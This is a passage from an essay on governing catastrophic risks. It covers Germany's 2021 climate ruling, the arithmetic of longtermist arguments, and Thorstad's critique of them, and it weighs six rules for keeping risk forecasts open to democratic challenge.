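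The complainants won their challenge over the years after 2030. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so a generation that uses up the emissions budget leaves the next one to face sudden and drastic restrictions, which the complainants called an "emergency stop". The court ruled unanimously that basic rights protect freedom over time as well as in the present. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify how emissions reductions would continue after 2030. The judges used a forecast to consider what people in the 2030s would still be free to do, which is close to what critics of forecasting want considered.

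Those critics can still call this depoliticisation, since judges used experts' figures to overrule an elected parliament. But the order gives them less support than they might expect, because the judges took the temperature goal from parliament's own Act and said that parliament could openly change it, though a weaker goal would need justification. They also ruled that parliament had to decide the size of later emission cuts, or at least the criteria for them, in a public legislative process, and that approving a government ordinance would not be enough. And they warned against fixing the path too early, in case that meant missing out on better technologies.

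The experts did bring some value judgements into the case. Germany's share of the carbon budget would be smaller if it reflected past emissions, and the court accepted that other methods were possible. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal won nothing. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the judges left open whether Germany owed them protection, because they found no violation either way. Buser, in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, considers the order rather limited despite its innovative reasoning, and attributes this to uncertainty about the budget.

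Parliament went further than the court had required. By August 2021 it had raised the 2030 target to 65 percent, added a target of 88 percent for 2040 and moved climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, according to *Was ist vom "historischen" Klima-Beschluss geblieben?* (Greipl and Hugo, 2026). The judgment was probably not the only cause, because the European Union was raising its own target and a German election was due in September. In 2024 a new coalition dropped the binding targets for individual sectors such as transport. The federal environment agency now expects Germany to narrowly miss its 2030 target unless the government does more.

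Citizens have kept using the courts, with mixed results. According to Avosetta, a group of environmental lawyers, the Federal Administrative Court ordered the government in January 2026 to substantially improve its climate programme. But that March the Federal Court of Justice refused to impose climate restrictions on companies without a basis in legislation, according to Morgan Lewis' *German Federal Court of Justice Sets Limits on Private Law Climate Lawsuits* (2026). Courts elsewhere may not help at all. In 2020 an American appeals court dismissed a case by 21 young people because it thought judges had no power to order the climate plan the plaintiffs wanted.

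The same forecast can serve opposing sides, so a carbon budget evidently leaves much about climate policy open to argument. Four people argued that Germany was wasting its carbon budget by closing its last nuclear power stations. The Constitutional Court rejected their complaint, mainly on formal grounds such as a missed deadline (Business Panorama's *Beschwerde gegen Stopp von Atomenergie-Nutzung scheitert vor Verfassungsgericht* (2026)). The environmental group BUND has since challenged three laws, including one that lets companies store captured carbon dioxide underground. Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* points out that the IPCC considers some storage necessary to meet the climate goals.

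### Reasons that people could accept

Nancy Fraser asked how Foucault's readers could tell acceptable power from unacceptable power. Many liberal philosophers would answer with public justification, the idea that a rule is legitimate only if the people subject to it could reasonably accept the reasons for it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls looked for reasons that citizens could share despite their different religions and philosophies. Gerald Gaus later argued that citizens need not share a reason, as long as each has a good enough one. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similar idea when they say that a forecaster's hunch can't justify restrictions.

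A quarantine rule can pass this test. Suppose health officials confine 1,000 people for 14 days because each has met someone with a dangerous infection. Fifty of them are infected, and each would have infected two others, so the rule prevents 100 infections if everyone complies. If the disease kills one patient in ten, as SARS did, the rule saves about ten lives, or one for every 1,400 days of confinement. If the disease kills one in a thousand, saving one life takes 140,000 days of confinement, or more than 380 years.

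A healthy woman among the 1,000 could accept the first rule. She loses two weeks, and the same rule protects her family when someone else is exposed. She could also reasonably expect officials to replace her wages, bring her food and let her go once tests show she's clear. The second rule would be much harder to justify to her.

Even a deadly disease does not justify an unfair rule. In 1900, San Francisco's health board closed off about twelve blocks of Chinatown because of plague. A federal court ended the quarantine that June, partly because officials were enforcing it only against Chinese residents. The judge also thought that confining thousands of people together would probably spread the disease.

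A ban on a line of research is harder to justify, because the harm it is meant to prevent may never have occurred. Mirror bacteria are a good test case. These hypothetical organisms would be made of mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise them. They asked researchers not to create such organisms without strong evidence that this was safe. Some of the 38 had worked towards making mirror cells.

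Nobody has a trustworthy probability for a disaster caused by mirror cells, but other scientists can examine the reasons for fearing one, for example by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. A ban would burden researchers who lose a project and patients who might lose a treatment. They could plausibly accept one that covers only living mirror cells, leaves mirror-image medicines alone and comes up for regular review. But if all synthetic biology were banned because some unknown discovery might turn out to be one of Bostrom's black balls, they couldn't be expected to accept it, since that reason applies equally to every science and gives them nothing to examine.

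The political theorist Chantal Mouffe and other critics of liberalism distrust the word "reasonably" because whoever decides which objections are reasonable can dismiss real opponents and then report that everyone could have agreed. The danger is real, since people who could accept a rule may not have accepted it. In an epidemic, officials can't collect consent before they act, so they have to rely on an imagined agreement at first. They rely on it less if people can contest the rule afterwards. Officials who decide not to restrict anything must also justify that decision to the people who would catch the disease.

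### Noah in mourning

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that picturing a disaster as certain can give people more choice. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), translated as *How to Think About Catastrophe*, he writes that people often know a disaster is likely but don't believe it until it has happened. His remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", is for people to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and look back from it to ask what they could have done.

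Dupuy often retells a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah has warned of the flood for years, but nobody has listened. One day he goes out dressed in mourning. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the story will become false.

If a forecast that everyone will drown is true, building an ark is pointless, but if the ark saves everyone, the forecast was false. A forecaster whose published figure triggers government action faces the same paradox. Dupuy tries to escape it by giving the catastrophe a small weight that never falls to zero. The catastrophe remains people's destiny unless they stay alert, and this prospect keeps them alert. He thinks nuclear deterrence has worked this way, since leaders on both sides were careful partly because war always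 seemed close.

Anders's carpenter does gain a choice, because he had not thought there was anything to decide. But Noah also offers an ark, and experiments suggest that frightening messages work better when people can do something about the danger. Nobody has measured whether doomsaying makes people imagine more futures or only makes them imagine one future more vividly. An official who says a disaster is certain when she expects to prevent it misleads the public, which would be entitled to trust her less afterwards. Giving a conditional forecast is more honest. Dupuy could reply that such forecasts leave people as unmoved as Noah's first warnings did, but his method still suits novelists and campaigners better than government statisticians.

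### Astronomical numbers

The defence is much weaker when it relies on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a moral priority of our time, often make this argument. Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present*, a critical essay, collects some of their calculations. Bostrom takes 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth as a conservative estimate. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save

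10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

which is a hundred million. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assume 10²⁴ future lives and calculate that every $100 spent on making AI safe could save a trillion of them.

Umbau reports that they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 percent. With the essay's other figures, that gives ten billion lives saved per $100, and a trillion would require a chance of 0.1 percent. The mistake hardly affects the conclusion, because no charity that helps people today can match either figure. But if the conclusion survives a hundredfold error in the probability, it hardly depends on evidence about that probability.

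Such arithmetic can also justify almost any restriction. If worldwide surveillance lowered the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸, it would count as saving a hundred million lives, but an equal increase in the risk of a permanent and equally bad tyranny would cancel that benefit. No evidence could show which change is larger, so the result depends on which one the analyst thinks of.

The calculations also often depend on one idea of what humanity is for. Bostrom has estimated that each century of delay in colonising our part of the universe loses 10³⁸ potential lives. Someone who hopes for a modest and lasting human life on Earth has no reason to count these unlived lives as a loss, so the estimate fails the test of public justification. Cremer and Kemp, whom Umbau cites, ask how researchers with such views can allow for the variety of futures other people want.

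The essay goes too far in the other direction when it endorses the claim that people can reliably affect only the present. The carbon dioxide that Germany emits before 2030 will keep warming the planet long afterwards.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of the longtermists' moral assumptions but disputes their calculations. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that the more dangerous the world is, the harder it is to show that reducing the danger has astronomical value.

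His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of all the centuries ahead is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

With a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and leave later risks as they are. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If they survive, they gain this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth *v* / *r*. The reduction is therefore worth

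*f* × *r* × *v* / *r* = *f* × *v*.

A higher risk of extinction means that more people need saving now, but also that those saved can expect a shorter future, and these two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

Thorstad then tries assumptions that favour the longtermists. If each century is worth more than the last, in equal steps, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth this century is worth only half as much as the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths as much. The value becomes very large only under the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The table gives his results for cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth this century, as multiples of the present century's value.

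| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad doubts that the perils will end so soon. Space settlements might protect humanity from asteroids, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate, and settlers could carry an engineered disease between planets. Ord also hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would reduce the risk by that much. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the danger.

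Longtermists can reasonably reply that they needn't be confident about the time of perils. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to the most favourable case in the table should value the reduction at at least 0.1 × 160 = 16 centuries, even if it's worth almost nothing in the other cases. But this brings back the earlier problem, because nearly all of the value now comes from one optimistic scenario, and nobody can check whether its probability is 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

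Thorstad's limit is also low only by astronomical standards. In his simple model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth ten years of life for all of humanity, which would be a huge gain by the standards of public health. He accepts that some prevention may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today.

### The people already alive

About 8.2 billion people are alive now, and their deaths are enough to justify a great deal of prevention. Suppose that a programme lowers the chance of human extinction over the next ten years by one in 10,000. Counting only people now living, it saves

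8.2 billion / 10,000 = 820,000 lives

in expectation. American regulators spend up to about $13 million to prevent one death. Even at $1 million per life, the programme would be worth $820 billion. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to the present generation, supports far more spending than the government now undertakes.

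This argument still depends on a probability, and a reduction of one in 10,000 is hard to verify. But that reduction is 10,000 times as large as the one in Bostrom's example, and the calculation can show that the programme is not worth funding. If the programme lowered the risk by only one in a billion, it would save about eight lives and be worth about $8 million, so evidence about its effects would matter. Many measures would also save lives in smaller disasters, as better disease surveillance does in any epidemic.

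Concern for the living doesn't justify everything that longtermists want. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be far worse, because it would also end the rest of human history. If only present lives count, the second war is about 1 percent worse. On that view, a sealed refuge where 5,000 people could outlast a catastrophe and rebuild would be a very expensive way to save 5,000 lives, and a government could defend it only by caring about people who don't yet exist.

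A society could justify building refuges without appealing to astronomical numbers of future people, since Jonas's duty to keep humanity going would be enough. Many people also want their language, their institutions or their grandchildren's world to outlast them. These are reasons to spend something on refuges, but not to sacrifice everything else to them.

### Who may question the assessors?

The case for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk is therefore strong, even on modest premises. Letting the assessors work outside public control would be a further step, and the best argument for it is that voters and politicians are short-sighted. The German judges wrote that election cycles make democracies slow to deal with long-term ecological problems, and that future generations have no voice in current politics. They concluded that a constitution may limit what a majority can do.

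The court had estimates with public methods and stated margins of error. It heard the government's objections to them and refused to make the Advisory Council's figure binding, and it did not conclude that experts should be immune from challenge. If the assessors had kept their methods secret, the young complainants could not have used the carbon budget, and the government could not have disputed it.

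High stakes make outside scrutiny more important, because a mistaken assessment can do harm on the same scale as the danger. Britain's pandemic planners were working on a real threat and would have benefited from more outside scrutiny.

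## Which rules keep risk-based governance open to challenge?

The young Germans could challenge their country's climate law because the carbon budget was public and a court would hear them. Other forecasts are much harder for outsiders to challenge. One of the best-known demands to change this came in 2021 from two existential-risk researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

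### Democratising risk

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. They describe it as a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanists value creating technologically enhanced successors to present-day humans. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever has it and whenever they live. Strong longtermists think the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the distant future. Someone who holds all three beliefs would see missing a vast and technologically advanced future as the great tragedy, which is why Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers even a contented society that stays as it is.

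Cremer and Kemp object that few people hold these beliefs, and that researchers who do are advising governments on behalf of humanity. They don't try to prove the beliefs false. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the broad group that includes utilitarians. In another, 90 percent of the members of a transhumanist association who responded were men. These figures show that the beliefs are unusual among philosophers and that transhumanists are an unusual group, but they don't show what most people want from the distant future. Cremer and Kemp accept that somebody still has to ask people what they want.

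Cremer and Kemp's other main concern is response risk, the harm that protective measures can do. They point out that the IPCC already counts responses as part of climate risk, along with the hazard, the people exposed to it and their vulnerability. They say existential-risk researchers mostly study hazards. In the 2024 version of *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter, they give the example of nuclear weapons, which led the United States to let the president alone order an attack that could kill millions. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This correlation doesn't show that the provisions caused the deaths, since governments may use them when a response is already going badly.

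The 2021 paper proposes four reforms. Researchers should separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They should borrow better methods of risk assessment from other fields, bring in people with more varied views, and put their policy recommendations to democratic judgement. The 2024 chapter combines the last two reforms and adds that researchers should state their moral and factual assumptions openly.

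Risk estimates can be separated from judgments about what is valuable, at least for extinction. A forecaster can estimate the chance that everyone dies without deciding what humanity's purpose is, whereas Ord's one-in-six estimate depends partly on what counts as a permanent loss of potential. But permanent tyranny is one of the disasters Cremer and Kemp fear most, and nobody can study it without some view of what makes a society bad.

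### The replies from existential-risk researchers

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post on a forum for effective altruists, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper from being published because they feared it would offend funders. Several grantmakers replied that the paper would not count against anyone. Their assurances were welcome, but critics still have reason to worry in a field with so few large funders.

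Some readers of Cremer's post also found the paper itself too broad, with more assertion than argument. The paper doubted the value of "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, without setting out the case for that approach. Cremer answered that the paper was closer to a research agenda, and that its point was how little peer-reviewed work supported basing policy on the idea. Others complained that the paper treated Bostrom's global surveillance system as a proposal, although he had offered it as the consequence of a hypothesis. She replied that he had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, so readers might well take it as advice.

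One reader argued that the three beliefs matter less than Cremer and Kemp think. Imagine someone who wants eight billion ordinary humans to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who gives a future life only 1 percent of the weight of a present one. If people live for 80 years, that is 1,250 generations, and the future counts for

1,250 × 8 billion × 0.01 = 100 billion present lives,

or more than twelve times the number of people now alive. This person would want to prevent extinction about as keenly as many longtermists do. She would have no reason, though, to treat a lasting halt in technology as a catastrophe, so she might support bans that a transhumanist would oppose.

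Readers also pointed out that future people can't vote, so a more democratic process might neglect them. Cremer and Kemp reply in effect that voters are cautious and would refuse both extreme risks and extreme remedies. They cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. But in a 2017 study by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60 percent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Democratic control doesn't guarantee a cautious choice, but it is still worth having because people can remove a government that chooses badly.

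The disagreement about democracy is smaller than it looks. Shulman and Thornley, who want much more spending on prevention, also say that democratic governments cannot base their catastrophe policy on the longtermist argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. The remaining dispute is over how to put a democratic limit into practice. Researchers, governments and critics have proposed or tried many rules for this, and six of them deal most directly with the criticisms of catastrophic-risk forecasts.

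### Publish the risk under each policy

If a government publishes the risk under several policies, a minister can't easily claim that science demands one of them. This partly answers the charge that forecasts depoliticise decisions, and it gives frightened readers options to choose between. Such conditional forecasts also avoid most of the problems of forecasts that change the outcomes they predict.

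The Imperial College forecast of March 2020 estimated deaths under different policies. Besides the 510,000 deaths in an unchecked epidemic, it projected about 250,000 if measures only slowed the spread, and far fewer if they suppressed it. Many people remembered only the first number, and some later called it a failed prediction, although it applied only if the country took no action. The team said it had not considered the economic effects of the measures, so a minister could compare deaths from the virus under each policy, but not the harm each policy would do. To account for response risk, forecasters would have to estimate that harm as well as the deaths.

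Forecasting each hazard under each policy requires much more guesswork. Six hazards and four policies need 24 estimates instead of six, and nobody will ever be able to check the ones for policies that the government rejects. Somebody also has to choose which policies to compare, and readers may not notice an option that the forecast leaves out.

### Publish the disagreement

After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, asked people at NASA how likely such a loss had been. Managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Averaging the two estimates on a logarithmic scale would have given about 1 in 3,000. That figure would have been far too low,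 and it would have hidden that the people who worked most closely on the shuttle were the most worried.

In "Keep it complex", a 2010 article in *Nature*, Andy Stirling argued for publishing such disagreements. He thought governments press advisers to treat every problem as a "risk", where people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities. He distinguished risk from uncertainty, where people know the outcomes but can't give sound probabilities; ambiguity, where they disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them; and ignorance, where they don't even know what might happen. When advisers say which of these they face, it is harder to use a confident number to end debate about a choice.

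Central banks already publish some of their disagreements. The Bank of England reports how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates, and the committee still reaches decisions. The main drawback of publishing disagreement is that ministers can pick whichever opinion suits them. Readers may also think experts are evenly split when only one in a hundred dissents, so the report should give the number on each side and their reasons.

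### Separate the assessors from those who decide

In 1999 the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State asked four physicists whether its new particle collider could destroy the Earth. The worry was that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They found the danger negligible. Another group calculated from astronomical evidence that the chance was below 1 in 50 million, and considered this reassuring. With about six billion people then alive, the limit allowed for up to

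6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 120 expected deaths.

The true risk was very probably far lower, and the collider has run since 2000 without harm. But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, objects to how the scientists judged what risk was acceptable. The people in charge of the experiment chose the advisers, who applied their own standards instead of a threshold set beforehand. Physicists are the right people to estimate the chance of a strangelet, but they have no special authority to decide how many expected deaths an experiment is worth.

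European food policy formally separates risk assessment from political decisions. During the epidemic of "mad cow disease", one British ministry was responsible both for supporting farmers and for protecting people who ate beef. It reassured the public for years, until the government announced in March 1996 that the disease was probably linked to a fatal human brain disease. The European Union later set up the European Food Safety Authority to assess risks, while the European Commission and member states decide what to do about them. Critics can then take a dispute about evidence to the agency and a dispute about values to politicians.

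This separation takes time and money, and it can give the false impression that the assessment contains no values. As Stirling told the same agency, whoever chooses the question has already settled a great deal. The separation works better if elected politicians publish the question and the level of risk they will accept before the assessors start.

### An "apolitical" body for New Zealand

The assessors' proper distance from politics is harder to settle. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) propose a new "apolitical", transparent and accountable body to oversee New Zealand's response to such risks. They argue that short election cycles make politicians neglect long-term dangers, and that officials may avoid work that would embarrass a minister. When they wrote, New Zealand's risk register was secret, and its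 pandemic planners, like Britain's, had concentrated on influenza.

They compare eight possible arrangements, including a ministry for the future, a select committee of parliament and a unit under the auditor-general. They prefer a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, working with a select committee. New Zealand already has a commissioner for the environment, who reports to parliament rather than to ministers. A commissioner for extreme risks could criticise the government without fear of its displeasure, but would have no power to give orders.

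That is a sensible balance, but the duties Boyd and Wilson list go beyond independent advice. The new body would rank risks by the "disutility" people could expect to avoid each year, which requires a view on how much future lives matter. It would seek agreement on acceptable risk among "stakeholders", including future generations, who can't say whether they agree. It would also spread through government the ideas of existential-risk institutes, including the two where Cremer and Kemp worked. Boyd and Wilson mention the possibly immense value of intelligent life as a moral consideration that "transcends" politics. Cremer and Kemp would call this a contested moral view, and calling it apolitical removes it from dispute.

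Boyd and Wilson also want the arrangements to resist "future policy reversal". They have reason to worry, because governments can, as they note, ignore or abolish independent advisers. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, let the post lapse after one five-year term and later abolished it. But a body that no later parliament could abolish would be a small example of lock-in. A fixed budget for several years, public reports and a duty on ministers to reply would protect a commissioner's independence fairly well while leaving the final decision to elected politicians. Boyd and Wilson's proposal is compatible with these measures, and they also favour a largely public risk register and citizens' juries to find out how much risk people accept.

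### Let affected people set the questions

Separating assessors from politicians does little for people whom both have ignored, such as the Sámi herders of Fosen. A citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lottery hear evidence and make recommendations, can bring in such views. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues say they want assessments of catastrophic climate risk to feed into this kind of open deliberation. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people from 49 countries, mostly online, to discuss the climate and ecological crisis before that year's UN climate talks, but the negotiators had no duty to consider its views.

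National citizens' assemblies have had better access to power but less control over the question. In 2020 six committees of the British parliament asked 108 citizens how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. The members discussed flying, diet and home heating in detail, but they weren't asked whether 2050 was too late or too soon, because Parliament had already set the date. To meet Stirling's criticism, an assembly would need to help choose the question before officials commission any forecasts.

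In "Artificial Canaries" (2021), Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, suggested a way to give the public time for this. AI experts would draw a diagram of technical milestones, with arrows showing which ones make others more likely. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good early warning, because progress there could soon bring progress in many places. The paper calls such milestones "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas. Officials would watch for these milestones, giving the public a chance to discuss what it wants before the important effects arrive.

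Using milestones as early warnings would make a distant forecast easier to discuss, since people can check whether each milestone has been passed. But experts still choose the milestones and decide how they are connected, so members of the public should first say which effects they care about. Someone worried about work would want different milestones from someone worried about weapons. Citizens' assemblies are also expensive per participant and take months. A hundred people can't represent eight billion in any electoral sense, so someone whom voters can remove from office must still approve their recommendations.

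### Make restrictions expire

An expiry clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless lawmakers vote to renew it. It targets response risk, especially emergency powers that outlast the emergency. In the earlier example with 100 futures, doing nothing preserved an expected 90. A policy that cut the risk from 10 to 1 percent could permanently rule out nine futures and still preserve slightly more.

Now suppose that each restriction has an even chance of being lifted later without the danger returning. A policy that restricts *k* futures then loses only half of them on average, and preserves

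0.99 × (100 − *k*/2).

With 18 restricted futures this comes to 90.09, just above the 90 that doing nothing preserves. With 19 it is about 89.6. The expiry clause therefore doubles the number of futures the policy may restrict, from nine to 18. The sum excludes what people lose while a restriction lasts, and it could last for most of their lives.

It also depends heavily on the two assumptions about lifting. If lawmakers lift only one restriction in eight, the limit falls to ten, barely higher than under permanent restrictions. If ending the restrictions lets some of the danger back in, the gain can disappear. A policy that restricts 18 futures does worse than inaction once the risk rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, while one that restricts 12 remains better than inaction until the risk reaches about 4.3 percent.

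Experience suggests that lawmakers often renew measures that are due to expire. Cremer and Kemp note that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions had an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The National Security Agency had used one of the other two to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress did not restrict that provision until 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed the practice, and let it lapse in 2020. The deadline gave opponents a vote they would otherwise have struggled to get, but the provision still lasted more than 18 years.

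Some protections should not expire by default. Few people would want the ban on biological weapons to lapse because a conference ran out of time to renew it, and companies would be reluctant to build power stations for a climate target that might expire in three years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which made it more secure but meant that states without nuclear weapons could no longer withhold renewal until the others disarmed further. Expiry suits powers over people, such as detention or surveillance, better than bans on making weapons.

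### Score past forecasts in public

Forecasters who never have to check their past forecasts can keep issuing warnings, or reassurance, whatever happens. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility regularly publishes a comparison of its economic forecasts with what happened and tries to explain the errors. The tournament organisers did something similar with their short-run questions. Those who keep risk registers could do the same, because most of the events they list are much more common than extinction.

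Suppose a register gives each of 20 unrelated risks a 10 percent chance of happening within five years. About two should happen. If six or more did, officials would have good reason to doubt the estimates, since the chance of that is only about 1 percent if the estimates are sound. They would learn little if none happened, since the chance of that is about 12 percent even with sound estimates. Officials could also score the register's predictions of how large each event would be and how it would unfold. For Covid-19, the British register would have scored fairly well on size but badly on how the event unfolded.

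Scoring forecasts takes little effort, but it can lead forecasters to stick to easy questions, and it can make someone whose warning led to successful prevention look like an alarmist. Reviewers should therefore score a conditional forecast only on what it predicted under the policy that the government adopted. They can score extinction forecasts only on the intermediate steps, and those scores may be weak evidence of accuracy on the final step.

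### What could go wrong

The obvious objection to these rules is that they cause delay when time is short. If an epidemic doubles every three and a half days, waiting a week makes it four times as large. The objection is strongest against the rule that affected people should set the questions, because no assembly can meet, learn and report in a week. Governments can reduce the problem by asking people before an emergency what they would accept, as the asteroid network agreed its thresholds in advance. They can also act first, set the measures to expire quickly and ask an assembly to review them before renewal.

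People who profit from doubt can exploit the demand for openness. In 1969 an executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The industry then spent decades promoting the few scientists who questioned the evidence that smoking kills. The rule that officials must publish expert disagreement is the most vulnerable, because a company can pay for dissent. Requiring every expert to declare their funding would help, as would publishing the reasons for each view so that others can test them. Expiry clauses are vulnerable too, because an industry can lobby again at every renewal.

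Some information is too dangerous to publish in full. In 2011 two research teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave out key details but dropped the request after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Secrecy probably damages conditional forecasts most, because an attacker could use a table of how far each of five protections lowers the risk of an attack to choose which one to defeat. Governments can publish the totals, show the details to a committee of parliament, and release those details later, once they no longer help an attacker. But secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, so someone outside the department should decide what to withhold.

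Participation can also be for show. After the yellow vest protests, President Macron of France convened 150 citizens to propose ways to cut emissions, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He rejected three of their 149 proposals straight away, including a speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour on motorways, and the government weakened many others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. An elected government is entitled to reject an assembly's advice, but it misleads people if it asks for their views when it has already decided.

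This too mainly threatens the rule about affected people, which is already the slowest of the six and among the most expensive. A government that wants to use it honestly can say beforehand which decisions are still open, let the members add their own questions, and publicly explain why it rejects any recommendation. The French citizens at least met again and graded their government's response in public.
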